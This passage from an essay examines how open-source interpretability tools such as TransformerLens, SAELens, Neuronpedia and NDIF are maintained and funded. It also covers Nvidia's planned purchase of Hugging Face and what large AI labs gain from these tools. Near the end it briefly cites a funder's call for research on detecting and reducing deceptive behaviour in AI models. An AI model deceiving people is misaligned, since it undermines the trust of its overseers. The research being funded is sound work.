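This was a good outcome by the standards of small open-source projects. The project lost its key person twice in about two years, and a competent engineer took over each time. But each handover depended on one person knowing another. Meyer and Larson also differed from most of the people who rescued abandoned projects in Avelino and colleagues' survey, who stepped in because they used the software themselves. Meyer wrote that he was not a researcher and would have to ask users what they needed.

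### From rebuilding models to wrapping them

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens contained its own general-purpose language model with settings for many variations. To support a new design, someone had to work out how it differed from the existing ones, write the missing parts, copy the published model's numbers into the right places and check that both versions gave the same output. Meyer found that many would-be contributors didn't know how to begin, and that getting the outputs to match was difficult. If a difference went unnoticed, researchers could end up studying a quirk of the copy that the real model didn't have.

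This arrangement was attractive because an experiment written once would run on every supported model. But support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and the list of requests kept growing. A better copying process would have helped only until companies released their next model designs.

Version 3.0 instead runs the original model code from Transformers, a free library of models that Hugging Face maintains, and wraps it in a common set of names. An adapter for each model design records which part of the original each name refers to. Researchers can still record and replace activations in the same way, but nobody has to rebuild the model first.

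The release supported 48 designs and about 9,000 models, or nearly 190 models per adapter. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen designs. The software should be able to load the 9,000 models, and the project separately lists those it has fully checked.

The time saved has to make up for a rewrite that took more than a year. Suppose rebuilding a design took 60 hours, an adapter takes 10, and the rewrite took 2,000. The project would then recover the time spent on the rewrite after 40 new designs. These figures are invented, but the project added about two dozen designs between the two versions, so it could plausibly recover the time within a few years. The new system should also prevent many of the errors that came from copying.

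For now, the new system adds some upkeep. The old one has to keep working until users have moved, and Larson warns that the code that translates old names into new ones takes real work to maintain. The old version rescaled a model's internal numbers by default to make them easier to analyse, and the new one does not. Someone repeating an experiment from 2023 may therefore get different activations unless they switch on a compatibility mode.

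Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters. AI-written contributions have burdened other maintainers, but a program can do much of the checking for adapters, since an adapter should give the same output as the original model. That test won't catch every mistake, because an adapter could attach the wrong name to a part without changing the output, but it takes much less work than investigating a doubtful security report.

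### What the wrapper owes to Hugging Face

TransformerLens already relied on Hugging Face for the models, and it now relies on the company's code for their internal structure too. If Hugging Face's programmers reorganise a model, an adapter that points to the old arrangement may break. Larson can tell users to stay on an older version of Transformers, but that version won't include the newest models. He has less work to do than before, but somebody else now controls when he has to do it.

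In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the company was selling because it needed more computing power and support, according to The Next Web (2026). Hugging Face had earlier turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. It stores and delivers more than 3 million models, and like the package registries' costs, its costs grow with use.

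Nvidia has a reason to keep the site free. People who download open models need chips to run them, so free models help sell Nvidia's main product, much as free gene data helped companies that sold drugs. Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to choose their models, software and chips. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) reports a suspicion that the site already slightly favours Nvidia hardware, and a worry that the purchase will make this worse.

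Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an essential distribution point for AI. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing.

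I think a bias towards Nvidia's chips would do little direct harm to interpretability researchers, since most of them already use those chips. A greater risk is that speed takes priority over access to the model's workings. Programs often run a model faster by combining several steps into one, without storing the intermediate results that interpretability researchers want to see. Transformers still offers slower versions of these steps, but a company that sells fast computing gains little from maintaining them.

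The open licence gives some protection, because if Nvidia neglected the Transformers code, anybody could copy it and continue developing it. But someone would still have to pay to store and deliver 3 million models, which a small research field could not do. Meyer's plan for the wrapper allowed for models from other sources, which would make a move easier.

### Who paid for the other tools

TransformerLens depended on small grants. Other shared interpretability tools have used small grants, federal money, or gifts from AI companies.

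| Tool | Source of money | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens (software) | Grants and donations | Public good |
| Neuronpedia (website) | Grants and donations | Public good, but its servers can become crowded |
| nnsight (software) and its computing service | US National Science Foundation | Public good (software) and common-pool good (computing time) |
| Gemma Scope (trained networks) | Google DeepMind | Public good |
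| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic, with help from a non-profit | Public good |

SAELens and Neuronpedia help researchers work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on a model's activations. It describes each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list. Researchers hope people can recognise what many of these features stand for, such as text about cats. Researchers use SAELens to train and analyse these networks, and Neuronpedia lets people search more than 50 million features in a browser.

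Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players guessed what single neurons in GPT-2 responded to. He turned it into a research tool within about a year. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he asked for $250,000 to run it for a year, including $90,000 for taxes and between $36,000 and $60,000 for servers and databases. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job himself. His earlier grants had run out by February 2024, and he was paying the costs himself until the Long-Term Future Fund took over the funding.

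Neuronpedia differs from a code library because it needs servers. A stored description of a feature is non-rival, but testing a feature on new text means running a model, and somebody has to pay for the computing time each test uses. Lin wanted to add larger models, which would have made tests more expensive.

A non-profit, Decode Research, now supports both tools and collects donations for them. Nanda also paid for work on SAELens. When Decode's main researcher left, Nanda asked another researcher, David Chanin, to apply for money and funded the whole request, according to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind, according to his Manifund page, but this money came from the same budget as his gifts to Meyer and Inspect Evals. He understood these tools and acted quickly, which a large foundation might not have done, but this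 arrangement left several shared tools dependent on one busy person noticing that they were in trouble.

In May 2024 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, gave Northeastern University $9 million for a much larger project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF (Northeastern University's *NSF funds democratizing AI research* (2024)). That would pay one maintainer for 150 years at the rate Meyer asked for. NDIF needs more because it runs very large models for other people. The biggest language model it lists, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them in memory requires at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, more than most academic groups can spare.

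Researchers write experiments with nnsight, a free library from the group behind NDIF, and send them to NDIF. The service runs each experiment on a model that is already loaded, which lets many people share one copy of the model, and returns the activations the researcher requested. One user's experiment can delay another's, as with time on the Webb telescope. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a partnership with Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. Researchers can also use nnsight without NDIF to run experiments on smaller models on their own computers.

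NDIF's grant is state provision in the strict sense. It has paid for equipment on a scale that small donors have not matched, but the service needs electricity and staff for as long as it runs. If the grant ended, NDIF could restrict access and charge for it, as TAIR did, but nnsight could not.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Tom Lieberum and colleagues reported that the work took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and that they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. At a list price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $450,000 a month. Google's own costs were surely lower, but a university group could hardly have attempted the project. Creating such a set is a best-shot problem, since one good set serves everyone.

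A finished set of autoencoders needs little upkeep, but it is made for one family of models. When Google brought out Gemma 3, researchers needed new autoencoders, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

Anthropic mainly contributed code. In May 2025 it released a library for circuit tracing, which draws a diagram of how features inside a model influence one another and the final answer. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built the library, and Decode put an interactive version on Neuronpedia. The library originally ran on top of TransformerLens, so Meyer had another important program to avoid breaking in the same year that he was asking strangers for $10,000.

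### How well does open source explain them?

Interpretability libraries fit Johnson's model, in which users write the programs they need, because nearly everyone who uses one can program and many understand the models they study. Meyer merged changes from 20 people in his first month, which is good evidence of this. As in other projects, users contribute less reviewing and planning. A researcher who needs one new model for a paper has a reason to add it, but little reason to spend a year redesigning the library so that the next fifty models are easier to add.

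The number of users is a weaker point, because five hundred repositories is a lot for a young field but very few compared with the number that use the software behind websites. A rich patron is therefore less likely to come forward. However, a small field makes it easier to find out who depends on a tool and ask them for help, which Log4j's developers could not do. Meyer had spoken to about a dozen users within weeks of starting.

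Few companies have a commercial reason to maintain these libraries. Red Hat could sell support for Linux because businesses relied on it, whereas most work with TransformerLens leads to a paper. This may be changing, as Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a company that plans to sell interpretability tools and has Anthropic among its investors. Goodfire has released some trained autoencoders for free, but it hopes to earn money from its own platform. It may therefore support shared tools that its product is built on but have little interest in a free tool that could replace that product.

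The career rewards are unusually strong. Nanda went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Bloom joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) that they believe Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported to work on sparse autoencoders. But much of the reward is probably for research done with the tools, and someone who gets such a job may stop maintaining the public version.

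These tools also become outdated faster than most software. TransformerLens remains more useful than a saturated test because it still works on GPT-2, and people still learn from that model. But it becomes less useful to researchers each time an important new model won't load. Research methods also change. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that it would give them lower priority. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 because other researchers were using sparse autoencoders. A donor who funds five years of maintenance can't be sure that anyone will still want the tool by the final year.

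### Do large laboratories have reason to help?

A large laboratory could gain more from TransformerLens than it would cost to maintain. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, teaches interpretability with the library, and laboratories hire from the same small pool of people. Suppose a company hires three researchers a year who already know the methods, and saves a month's training on each. If a month of a researcher's time costs $25,000, the company gains $75,000 a year, compared with the $60,000 a year that Meyer's rate came to.

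But several laboratories are in this position, so they face a volunteer's dilemma of their own. They would also lose less than most users if the library failed, because they have their own tools. Public libraries can't load the closed models that matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic, so an engineer who improves TransformerLens doesn't directly help her employer study its main product. She might still learn from contributing, as Nagle found for Linux, but she may learn as much from colleagues who work on the internal tools.

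Gemma Scope and the circuit-tracing library show that companies will contribute under some conditions. Google's autoencoders fit only Google's models, so rivals gained little from them directly, while outside researchers had a new reason to study Gemma. Anthropic's library let outsiders test a method Anthropic had invented. Both releases carried the company's name and had a definite end. The companies' involvement continued after the first release, as Neuronpedia announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026. But Neuronpedia, the site that displays their work, belongs to a small non-profit that asks the public for donations.

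Other funders have a similar preference for new work. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. The smallest of these grants is ten times Meyer's full goal. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes paid for upkeep, but its managers found such work hard to judge. They gave $99,330 to a group that built and maintained about 15 websites and other projects for the AI safety community, although two of the managers who examined the request had doubted that it was good enough. The fund also became stricter about interpretability grants because other funders had entered the field. That was reasonable for research, but those funders were not necessarily paying maintainers.

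That fund is now closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which is for early-stage work. TransformerLens is four years old, so its maintainer would have to persuade such a fund that keeping an old tool working deserves funding as much as starting a new one. *Closing the LTFF* describes other funders' interest in spending billions of dollars from AI company employees, so industry money may reach shared tools through staff even if the companies don't pay directly.
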